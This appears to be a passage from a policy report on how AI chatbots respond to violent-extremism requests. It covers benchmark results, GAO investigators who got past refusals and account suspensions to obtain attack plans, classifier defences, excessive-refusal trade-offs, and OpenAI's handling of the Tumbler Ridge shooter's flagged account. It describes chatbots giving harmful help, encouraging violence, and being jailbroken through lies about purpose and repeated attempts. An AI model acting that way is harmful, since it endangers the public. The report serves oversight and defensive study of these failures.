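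Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of responses and refused in 68 percent, so in at least 8 percent it discouraged him without refusing. Some of those responses may have been hedged compliance.

Gizmodo fairly calls the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases, which is consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 57 to 79 percent. The equivalent range for My AI is roughly 42 to 66 percent, which overlaps with Claude's. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because each product gave four responses per scenario and those four are probably similar. But sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between Claude and Perplexity.

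### The companies' objections

OpenAI told reporters that the researchers had used adversarial tactics designed to bypass its safeguards, according to SOFX. That description doesn't fit the method well. People trying to bypass safeguards usually hide their purpose, but these researchers scattered clues to it, which made refusal easier to justify.

A weaker version of the objection has some force. The worrying remarks came before the practical question, and a question about a school's layout looks innocent when a filter checks each message separately. However, people working themselves up to violence could easily talk to a chatbot in this order. The test also used the same method on all ten products, and Claude usually detected the warning signs.

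Several companies told reporters that they had updated their products since the test. This is a good reason not to treat the percentages as current, since the researchers had finished more than two months before IBTimes UK reported publication on 11 March 2026. But it doesn't show that the updates worked, which the companies could show by rerunning the 18 scenarios and publishing the results. The GAO later succeeded with all four chatbots it tested, which isn't encouraging, though it doesn't say which product gave which result.

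A better criticism is that *Killer Apps* did not measure uplift. Anyone can find a campus map or a comparison of hunting rifles online, so a response that CCDH counted as assistance may have given the user almost nothing new. The study is better evidence of whether chatbots recognise a dangerous teenager and react properly, and for that question it matters more that they almost never discouraged the user than that they provided this information.

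### How the rankings compare

Broader safety tests help show which results are flukes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reproduce scores from HELM, Stanford University's public collection of AI tests. HarmBench contains many kinds of harmful requests, and the content-safety part of AIR-Bench includes violent extremism. Scores on both run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. The grades in the last column, from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), assess how each company manages risk, not how its models answer. A dash means that the developer was not part of that test.

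| Developer | Killer Apps | HarmBench | AIR-Bench content safety | Company grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused 68% | 0.92 | 0.88 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Assisted 61% | 0.98 | 0.83 | C |
| Google | Assisted in over half | 0.65 | 0.73 | C |
| Meta | Assisted 97% | 0.66 | 0.78 | D+ |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.81 | D- |
| Z.ai | – | – | 0.62 | D- |
| xAI | – | 0.40 | 0.51 | F |
| DeepSeek | Assisted in over half | 0.47 | 0.54 | F |

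Anthropic's good results are the most consistent across tests. Claude came first or close to first in the July pilot, *Killer Apps* and both HELM tests, and had the lowest average risk score in ISD's conversations about radicalisation. These tests used different methods and several versions of Claude, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain the pattern. But these rankings are relative, and Claude still failed to refuse in almost a third of the *Killer Apps* cases.

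OpenAI's models do at least as well as Anthropic's when the request is plainly harmful. Their weaker result in *Killer Apps* suggests that they were worse at connecting a harmless-looking question to what the user had said earlier. This inference rests on one test, and OpenAI has since replaced the models tested.

DeepSeek also did poorly in both HELM tests and *Killer Apps*, although it did well in ISD's conversations. xAI scored lowest in both HELM tests, yet its chatbot Grok was among the least risky in ISD's study. Evidently, a chatbot can argue against extremist ideas and still answer practical questions it should refuse, or the reverse.

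Meta AI, a chatbot for consumers, assisted in 97 percent of the *Killer Apps* responses, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older model for developers to download, scored 97 out of 100 for safety in October. Neither number is a score for Meta as a whole, because they come from different products and tests. The tests also differed in difficulty, since someone who announces that he is a terrorist is easier to refuse than a teenager who drops hints.

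Several striking results each rest on a single test, including the high ranks of Falcon3 and MiniMax, My AI's second place, Perplexity's 100 percent and Character.AI's encouragement of violence. Mistral's low rank in July has some indirect support, because the Future of Life Institute placed the company last of nine in its index, with a score of 0.33 against Anthropic's 2.66. But the index grades policies and practices, so it doesn't show that Mistral's models answer more harmful requests.

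Developers' documents explain only a little of the differences. GNET found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of prohibited content that the company tests, and that Anthropic used extremism as a scenario when testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. This matches the order of the three companies in the table, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in those cards, and a company may run tests that it doesn't describe.

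### Open or closed release, country, size and price

Tech Against Terrorism concludes that open versus closed release did not separate the models that refused from those that assisted in July. An open-weight model ranked beside Claude at the top, and two hosted products, Perplexity and Meta AI, did worst in *Killer Apps*. The pilot included only four closed models, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two groups. ADL, an American organisation that works against antisemitism, by contrast considers closed models typically better protected. It reached this view after testing open-weight models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta with prompts that included requests about explosives.

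Part of this disagreement may come from whether testers count a closed product's content filters as part of the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a model safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This realistically imitates what a determined user would do, but a gap between the groups could reflect the missing filters even if developers trained both kinds of model equally well to refuse.

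For a model in the form its developer released, then, knowing that its weights are open says little about how readily it will refuse.

A developer's country is also a poor guide. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba scored higher than Google and Meta on AIR-Bench's content-safety questions, and MiniMax did well in July, but DeepSeek and Z.ai did badly on AIR-Bench. American developers are at both the top and bottom of the HELM results. A purchasing rule that banned Chinese models and accepted American ones would exclude some of the better performers and admit weaker ones, such as xAI's.

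The evidence on size is weaker. Falcon3's largest version has about ten billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion. Both are small by current standards, yet both scored well. Small models may also have an advantage in a benchmark that measures usable help, because a model that knows less more often gives a useless answer. None of the tests compares large and small models from the same developer while holding everything else constant, as a fair test of size would require.

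All ten products in *Killer Apps* have a free version, and their results ranged from mostly refusing to always assisting, so offering a free version doesn't by itself explain poor safeguards. There has been essentially no testing of whether a company's paying customers get a more or less willing model than its free users, but Tech Against Terrorism plans to compare free and paid access in later runs.

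Policymakers who want to know whether a particular model is safe will therefore have to test it, or require someone else to. The subject of the question and its stated purpose predicted the July results better than any of these general labels did.

### What the tests miss

Testing with single questions probably makes the models look safer than they are. Most people who get a refusal will rephrase and try again, and in ISD's study the average risk rose over ten exchanges. But single-question tests also leave out account bans and other protections that work over time. Tech Against Terrorism calls its July figures a deliberately conservative floor, which is fair for the models' answers but less clearly so for the whole service.

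An English-only test leaves out the languages that many terrorists use. Boko Haram's members and Islamic State's Bengali-language supporters might get more or fewer refusals than English speakers, and the July results don't indicate which. If developers wrote most of their refusal examples in English, safeguards would probably be weaker in other languages.

The results also depend on graders' judgement, particularly for hedged compliance. One grader may think a vague paragraph after a warning is harmless, while another thinks it gives a beginner a start. Windeler and Rice credit *Killer Apps* with extensive expert validation and human annotation, and are basing their own benchmark partly on its approach. Publishing how often two graders independently agreed would help readers judge any of these studies. An outside check of the graders would also help, since CCDH campaigns for stricter regulation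 and Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers use its list of misuses.

The HELM scores are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced several times. A developer's position across several generations of models is more informative than one old score, and only Anthropic has anything like a consistent record.

Another weakness of the July pilot is that every prompt was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have ranked first. Falcon3's high rank could partly reflect excessive caution. XSTest, another part of HELM, checks for this by including harmless requests that sound dangerous. Claude scored 0.96, GPT-5 0.97 and Gemini 0.99, so Claude and GPT-5 did not earn their high HarmBench scores by refusing everything. However, these scores are so close to the maximum that XSTest may be too easy to reveal smaller problems.

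Artificial Analysis deals with this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same type of harm. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. The test covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves harder judgements for later versions.

The trade-off is much worse for some subjects than others. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about knives, and 20 of them are planning an attack. Raising the refusal rate from a third to 80 percent, the models' rate for explosives, would turn away about nine more of the planners, who could buy a knife anyway. It would also turn away about 470,000 more people with innocent questions, such as cooks, collectors and anglers. Very few people have an innocent reason to read detailed instructions for an improvised chemical weapon, so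 developers have a much stronger case for closing the gap in refusals there first.

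## Why safeguards on hosted models fail and what would strengthen them

Hosted models should be the easiest to protect, because the company running them can put checks between the user and the model and change those checks at any time. In spring 2026 the GAO tested whether the checks would stop someone who kept trying. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had a safeguard activate at some point, but all four eventually supplied an attack plan.

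### The GAO's covert tests

*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of the four chatbot services that were most used in April 2026. After talking to experts, the GAO chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each service to one scenario and labelled the results A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product produced which plan.

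Each service produced a plan with a method and specific locations in less than 12 hours. Both bomb plans gave an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans suggested only a season. In every test, the service refused a prompt, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these obstacles with techniques the GAO calls common. One service locked the GAO's account only after providing the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Another erased parts of a conversation about the grid's vulnerabilities, possibly by mistake.

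The GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check only the parts of the plans that it could check safely. The experts included a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News. Nobody built or attacked anything, so "viable" is an informed judgement about a written plan.

*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that site visits turned up mistakes in the plans. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and at another site high walls would have made the targets hard to see. These mistakes don't make the plans harmless, because an attacker could discover them by visiting, but the visit would give guards and police a chance to notice him.

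The GAO tested four services once each and succeeded every time. If investigators like these had a 47 percent chance of success per test, they would succeed in all four only about 5 percent of the time, so their true success rate across such services was probably higher than 47 percent. The tests couldn't rank the companies even if the GAO had published their names, because each service faced only one of the two scenarios, and one may have been easier. The results also don't apply to a user who gives up at the first refusal, because a single test could involve many hours of trying.

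### What the companies said

Anthropic told the GAO that it took the finding seriously. It did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but it said it could not verify the results. The GAO withheld the details from the public, though ABC News reports that the agency shared its findings with the companies on request. Perhaps Anthropic did not receive enough detail to reproduce the test.

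Google replied that the GAO had tested earlier models and that Google was still improving its models. The objection is fair, since about six months passed between the tests and the report's release on 18 November. Any audit this slow will describe models that developers have already updated or replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains.

SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. It also pointed out that the GAO had used a paid American account, which has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. But Boko Haram's factions had paid subscriptions too, so payment is poor evidence that a customer is harmless.

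The companies also objected that the GAO had no control group to show what a search engine would have provided. They are right that this limits what the tests show about uplift. The GAO says the services assembled existing information within hours rather than weeks or months, but that comparison is an estimate. The GAO could easily have checked it by giving another investigator a search engine and the same 12 hours.

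The objection is much weaker as a defence of the safeguards. Each service had treated at least some of the investigators' requests as something to block. Even if the answers were available elsewhere, the products failed to enforce their companies' own rules.

### Refusal training and the problem of stated purpose

Refusal training is the innermost layer of protection. Because it works through the model itself, it can use everything in the conversation, including the user's stated reason for asking. A well-trained model can tell a journalist why a bomb failed to explode without explaining how to fix it.

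This flexibility is also a weakness because the model has no way to check the user's explanation. In Tech Against Terrorism's July tests, models complied far more often with self-described researchers than with users who admitted a harmful purpose. A claim of good purpose helps separate honest users from dishonest ones only if dishonest users make it less often, and nothing deters them from lying to a chatbot.

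Refusal training can also fail on requests that differ from the training examples. A developer can add more examples, but if it trains too broadly, the model starts refusing harmless questions that sound like dangerous ones, such as a historian's questions about a bombing campaign. A police instructor preparing a class may have to use a product with weaker safeguards. Correcting excessive refusals usually means retraining the model and checking that nothing else has become worse.

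Ignoring the user's stated purpose would be safer but would make the model less useful to these people. A better solution is to verify the purpose outside the conversation, for example through an agreement with a police force or university. The company can then relax particular safeguards for that customer, much as Anthropic offers Mythos alongside the more restricted Fable.

### Filters on questions and answers

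Output filters, which check the model's answer rather than the user's message, are particularly useful against users who lie about their purpose, because working bomb instructions are dangerous whatever the user said to get them. A company can also update a filter without retraining the model.

Filters on a model's answers can act too late, because most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. Holding the answer until a filter has checked all of it delays every user, while checking it along the way means judging unfinished text. Deleting the answer afterwards achieves little if the user has already read or copied it. The same is true of locking the account after the answer arrives, as one service did in the GAO's tests.

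Filters miss kinds of dangerous material that their developers didn't anticipate, and material that is dangerous only in combination. They can also block legitimate users. A filter that checks only the answer can't tell a bomb disposal officer who needs a technical detail from a plotter, and a researcher who studies extremist manuals may find that the service won't summarise them. Each filter also requires extra computing for every conversation, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with weapons.

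### Reviewing whole conversations

Planning an attack involves many ordinary subjects, such as maps, public events, vehicle hire and opening hours. A chatbot that refused to discuss them would be of little use. The questions may look dangerous only when read together, so a filter that checks each message separately can approve every part of a plan it would have blocked as a whole.

Reviewing the whole conversation helps, but it may still leave little reason to suspect a user. As an invented example, suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that each of five harmless questions is twice as common among plotters as among other people. If the questions are otherwise unrelated, someone who asks all five is 32 times as likely as the average user to be a plotter, but the chance is still only about one in 31,000. If each question were ten times as common among plotters, the chance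 would be about one in 11, which would justify review by a trained person.

Reviewers therefore need distinctive combinations of clues, and an explicit threat is stronger evidence than any number of questions about maps. They also need a plotter's whole record, which no single company has when the plotter uses several services, as Boko Haram's trained users did.

This layer also intrudes the most on privacy. A journalist protecting a source or a detective working undercover may be unwilling to use a service whose staff might read the conversation. Some monitoring is already normal. In an earlier report, the GAO found that commercial developers say they watch for improper use after release, and one said it restricts users who break its policies. But such restrictions usually come after the model has answered, so review works best when it can also pause a conversation before the model supplies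 the last piece of harmful information.

### Why persistence matters

Repeated attempts can defeat a safeguard that usually works. If a safeguard has a 90 percent chance of blocking each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all ten of a user's attempts is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The user therefore has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The table extends this hypothetical example.

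| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. A model may refuse ten versions of a question for the same reason, in which case the last nine attempts add almost nothing to the chance of success. Suppose one user in ten has an approach that always works and nobody else's approach ever does. A test that counts attempts would again find a 10 percent success rate, but the share of users who succeed would stay at 10 percent even if everyone tried ten times.

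Users also learn from their own failures and from each other, so later attempts are more likely to work. But the company can treat repeated refusals as a warning and apply stricter filters to the rest of the conversation or suspend the account.

Because a refusal rate per question misses all of this, a better measure is how many skilled testers get past the safeguards within a fixed number of hours, and how many different harmful questions their method then works on. The GAO's tests come closer to this than the single-question benchmarks, but they covered only four services.

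### Evidence that stronger filters work

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and prohibited content. They used a language model to generate many harmful and harmless examples from the list, then trained input and output filters on them. The output filter checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop the response partway.

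In an automated test with 10,000 prompts designed to defeat safeguards, 86 percent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. On real traffic, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. Outside testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking Sharma and colleagues' earlier prototype without finding a method that worked across most of the forbidden questions, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

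When Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved version in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels within about a week. Only a small share of this motivated group succeeded, but a single published method could have helped many others.

Anthropic later reduced both the computation its safeguards need and the share of traffic they refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that judges each answer in the context of the conversation, which partly addresses the problem of harmful requests split into harmless-looking pieces. A lightweight filter screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computation. Together with other changes, this cut computation to about one-fortieth of what the second filter would need alone. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic.

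These results come from a developer testing its own product, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has independently found a similar improvement. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Strong filters therefore increase the time and skill that misuse requires, which should deter many lone users but fewer organised groups.

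Amazon's success in reducing radiological uplift is weaker evidence for filters, because the company changed its model's training at the same time.

A service can have a low average rate of false refusals and still wrongly refuse many requests from a few professions. If scientists in sensitive fields send 1 percent of a service's requests and receive all of its false refusals, an overall rate of 0.05 percent means the service wrongly refuses 5 percent of their requests. Developers should report false refusals separately for the people most likely to encounter them, and give those people a way to appeal.

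### Extending the filters to explosives and attack planning

Extending the filters to explosives is easier. Few people have an innocent reason to read detailed bomb-building instructions, and an output filter can screen for them whatever reason the user gives. The two-stage design also makes wider coverage practical, because the filter that uses more compute would run on only a small share of conversations.

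The difficult part is deciding which questions about explosives to block. Mining engineers, demolition crews, mine-clearance charities, film technicians and chemistry students all ask about explosives, and they far outnumber the people who need advice on dangerous pathogens. A good filter would block instructions detailed enough to help someone build a device, but allow accounts of how an attack happened and advice on staying safe around old munitions. Developers would need bomb technicians to label the training examples, and matching sets of harmless questions from each profession to find out whom the filter blocks by mistake.

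A service could answer in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail instead of blocking the whole answer. OpenAI has trained its models to do this since GPT-5, in 2025. A general answer would help a journalist more than a refusal does, but graders would have to check that it doesn't become another form of hedged compliance.

Attack planning is harder to filter because most of its parts have legitimate uses. A filter that blocked discussion of crowded events or electrical substations would inconvenience event organisers and engineers every day. Finished plans are more distinctive. The GAO's plans combined a real place with a method of attack, and the bomb plans added a date and time. Very few people need that combination, so companies could start by training output filters to recognise complete plans against real targets. The filters would have to cover images as well as text, since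 the services in the grid tests also produced maps and pictures.

Some people do need such plans. Police write exercises about attacks on real buildings, and security consultants look for weaknesses in their clients' sites. Verified access would suit them, and there are few enough of them for a company to check. Novelists would mostly have to use invented places.

An output filter would still miss a plotter who gathers the pieces separately and puts them together himself. Conversation review might catch him but would also raise many false alarms, so it makes more sense to start with users who have also expressed a wish to hurt people. That would not have stopped investigators who concealed their purpose throughout, but it might have stopped some of the testers posing as teenagers in *Killer Apps*, who gave the chatbots many signs that they intended violence.

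## Account checks, monitoring and reports to the police

After a filter blocks an answer, the user still has an account and can ask again. The company that hosts the model can also act on the account itself. It keeps logs of conversations, which software can scan for signs of violence and staff can then read. The company can close the account, look for the user's other accounts, ask for identification before turning on a sensitive ability, warn other companies, or report the user to the police.

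OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company combines most of these steps. Automated systems scan what users write and pass suspicious accounts to trained reviewers, who read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. A reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and users can appeal. The company reports only the most serious cases to the police.

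Business accounts probably get much less of this attention. The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) reports that more than nine million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans whose terms largely keep their conversations away from OpenAI. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but a source in the AI industry called them "a total blind spot". That matters because a specialist in threat assessment (judging whether a troubled person is likely to become violent) described to the magazine half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible workplace violence in the corporate sector.

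### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about 25 other people and shot herself. The attack may well fall outside the legal definition of terrorism, but it is the clearest known case in which an AI developer saw warning signs and did not tell the police.

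OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. A lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning". *B.C. officials "shocked" and "angry"* (Joveski, 2026) reports that Mother Jones later alleged that the conversations covered a possible mass shooting at a shopping mall. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the account and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not show a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

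The attack was still eight months away, so OpenAI may have been right that it was not imminent. The problem is the imminence test itself, because people who plan violence often take months. The Finnish school attacker made hundreds of chatbot queries over nearly four months, according to Mother Jones. A rule that covers only imminent threats leaves out most of the period in which police, doctors or relatives could intervene.

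The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return. But the company found her second account only after her name became public. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged users to open new accounts after a deactivation.

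There is still little evidence about what she did with the second account. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a November report in Mother Jones that ChatGPT gave her technical advice about weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. Those conversations presumably took place on the second account, since OpenAI had closed the first. If the allegations are right, failing to link the two accounts may have done as much harm as failing to call the police. Mother Jones has good sources on the case, but its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the allegations need checking against the full logs.

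It is hard to know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. At one point they took guns from the house and later returned them, though she did not use those guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. An officer who received OpenAI's report might have filed it with the rest of her records. But nobody had both the police's knowledge of this history and OpenAI's knowledge that she was writing about shooting people, and together they looked much worse than either did alone.

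### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the attack. Four Canadian ministers and a parliamentary secretary met the company on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that OpenAI now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral. She said OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger the automated system.

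O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its reporting criteria before the shooting. She did not mention in her letter any review of accounts already banned under the old criteria. A developer that changes its reporting rules should routinely review such accounts, because there are far fewer of them than active accounts and staff have already read them once.

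In April, OpenAI's chief executive apologised to Tumbler Ridge in a public letter, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner first asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the documents in September. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order, as The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Victims' families have also sued the company.

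After the shooting, Canadian authorities promised to make technology companies report threats. The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, but the first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada does less than that. It would require a new commission to issue guidelines on when a service "should notify" the RCMP, what information to send and how. Under Section 12, nothing in the act requires a company to search its service for harmful content, apart from possible rules on sexual abuse material.

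Chatbot companies would have firmer duties towards the user. If someone expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This could help a suicidal teenager with violent thoughts, but a committed plotter would probably learn not to reveal their intentions.

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December, when *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) quoted the responsible minister citing Tumbler Ridge in its defence. The law professor Michael Geist complains that the government has left dozens of important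 questions to later regulations (*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). The rules on reporting to the police would also come later, so nobody can yet say how many reports the law would produce.

### Published thresholds and figures

| Standard | What it takes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI "may" refer the case |
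| OpenAI, April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user names no target, method or time | OpenAI notifies police |
| OpenAI, when a government asks for data in an emergency | A good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | OpenAI may hand over data |
| Bill C-34 guidelines | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | The company should notify the RCMP in circumstances the commission will set |

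The third standard comes from OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, which applies when an official has already asked for user data. Referrals that OpenAI initiates still require an imminent risk, though the company says it now applies the word more flexibly. The Canadian wording doesn't include imminence, and "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk is a much easier standard to meet than a credible threat. The Canadian wording would very likely have covered the June 2025 account.

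Anthropic reserves the right to report people who try to get around its controls, as Blazakis noted in his comparison of usage policies, but this does not specify when it would report them. The gap matters because threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that urgent cases have involved models from companies other than OpenAI. In June 2026, members of Congress Foushee and Thompson (2026) wrote to both OpenAI and Google DeepMind about shootings linked to their chatbots. A fair comparison of developers would require knowing what test each company's reviewers apply and how many accounts met it.

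OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for user data, but not the number of times OpenAI reported violence to the police or banned accounts for violent extremism. It lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, along with 146 other requests for the content of conversations. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 10 emergency requests in the previous six months, and OpenAI disclosed data in only one of those cases.

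OpenAI does count its reports of child sexual abuse material, and it sent 126,597 of them to the American clearing house in the same six months. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. The figure shows that a developer can run a reporting system on a large scale, but reporting violent conversations is a very different task. Abuse images are illegal in themselves and software can often match them to known files, whereas a violent conversation is usually lawful and someone has to guess what its author will do next.

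### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Every rate in the following example is invented.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly what OpenAI reported in September 2026, and one in 10 million is plotting an attack. A detector that catches 90 percent of these 120 plotters finds 108. If it also wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else, it flags about 120,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users is a plotter.

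Suppose human reviewers then check every flagged user, correctly keeping 90 percent of the flagged plotters and clearing 99 percent of the flagged innocent users. At 15 minutes per case, the work would occupy about 750 full-time staff. Alternatively, the company could raise the detector's threshold so that it catches only half of the plotters but wrongly flags one innocent user in a million.

| Method (invented rates) | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Plotters among those flagged | Plotters missed |
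|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 108 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 12 |
| Detector and human review | 97 | 1,200 | 1 in 13 | 23 |
| Higher threshold alone | 60 | 1,200 | 1 in 21 | 60 |
| Higher threshold and human review | 54 | 12 | 4 in 5 | 66 |

Human review removes 99 percent of the false alarms but also dismisses 11 plotters. If the threshold is raised as well, about four in five reports to the police are correct, but more than half of the plotters go unnoticed. No setting avoids both kinds of error. A one-in-13 chance that someone is planning a killing would surely give police reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, but a company looking for a "credible and imminent" risk might well not report it.

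The example is optimistic in two ways. Reviewers read the same conversations as the software, so both may mistake a novelist's realistic murder plot for a real one. The figures also cover only one week. Most of the 120 plotters would be the same people the following week, but many of the false alarms would concern new people. If all of them did, about 62,000 innocent people would be referred in a year at the rate in the second row. However, a plotter who is missed one week may be detected the next.

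Evidence from outside a conversation improves the odds of identifying a real threat more than rereading the conversation does. Knowing that a user owns a gun, has threatened a classmate or recently left hospital can distinguish that user from another whose chats look identical. A chatbot company rarely knows such things and the police often do, so it makes sense for the company to refer some cases to the police even when its own evidence isn't enough to call the threat credible.

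Given these numbers, OpenAI cannot report every account its software flags. The numbers are a weaker defence of its decision in June 2025, because by then the software and the reviewers had singled out the account and employees were arguing about it. OpenAI could settle the matter, without identifying anyone, by publishing how many other accounts reached that stage in the same month without their users going on to commit violence. Reporting five such accounts would have been easy, but the managers' caution looks more reasonable if there were 5,000.

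### Should the law require reports?

A legal duty to report could cover only what a company's reviewers have found, or it could also require the company to look. The first is much easier to justify. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though lawmakers designed that rule for social networks and similar services, and it is less clear how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot. A duty to look would mean permanent surveillance of more than a billion people for the sake of perhaps a hundred. However, a duty that depends on knowledge gives a company a reason not to look, and some business accounts already go unmonitored. The law could require large services to have a review process and describe it publicly, without dictating how much they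 must search.

Michael German, a former FBI agent who works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police sometimes mishandle reports. Both are good objections, and the Tumbler Ridge case supports the second. A mistaken report can bring armed officers to the home of someone in distress, and OpenAI cited the distress police can cause as one reason for caution. German still thinks developers should be liable when their products encourage harm.

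Penalties could lead to more false alarms. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article from The Epoch Times that a Canadian advocacy group republished, points out that unclear duties backed by fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue give companies a strong incentive to play safe. A company that can be fined for failing to report a user, but not for reporting one by mistake, is safest if it reports everyone. Regulators could avoid much of this by punishing companies that have no working process, rather than those that honestly misjudge individual cases.

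Many users confide in chatbots about violent thoughts they will never act on, and some will stop if they expect the police to read what they write. That is a loss for them, and it also deprives reviewers of information, since plotters leave warning signs in chatbot conversations partly because they think of them as private. Therapists in many places already have to warn others about a dangerous patient, and people still go to therapists. But a therapist knows the patient and very rarely makes such a report. The comparison therefore supports a narrow duty to report, based on human judgement, and gives little support for automatic reports.

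A detector can also be wrong more often about some groups than others. If its developer trained it largely on jihadist material, it may flag ordinary religious phrases in Arabic or a student's anger about a war. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists equality and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects, and the commission would have to consider equality and privacy when it writes its guidelines. Before using a detector, developers can test for this problem by running harmless conversations in many languages through it, and they can publish the error rates. They also need reviewers who read those languages, or the detector's mistakes will pass review.

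Police seem able to handle the referrals if the company reviews cases first. In the invented example, a country with 2 percent of the users would receive about 26 referrals a week, two of them correct. By comparison, Britain's Prevent programme handled about 133 a week in the year to March 2024. Without human review, the same country would receive about 2,400 a week, and officers would soon stop reading them. The reports should go to a specialist team that can combine them with school, medical and police records where the law allows, because a local officer would have little basis for acting on strange conversations alone.

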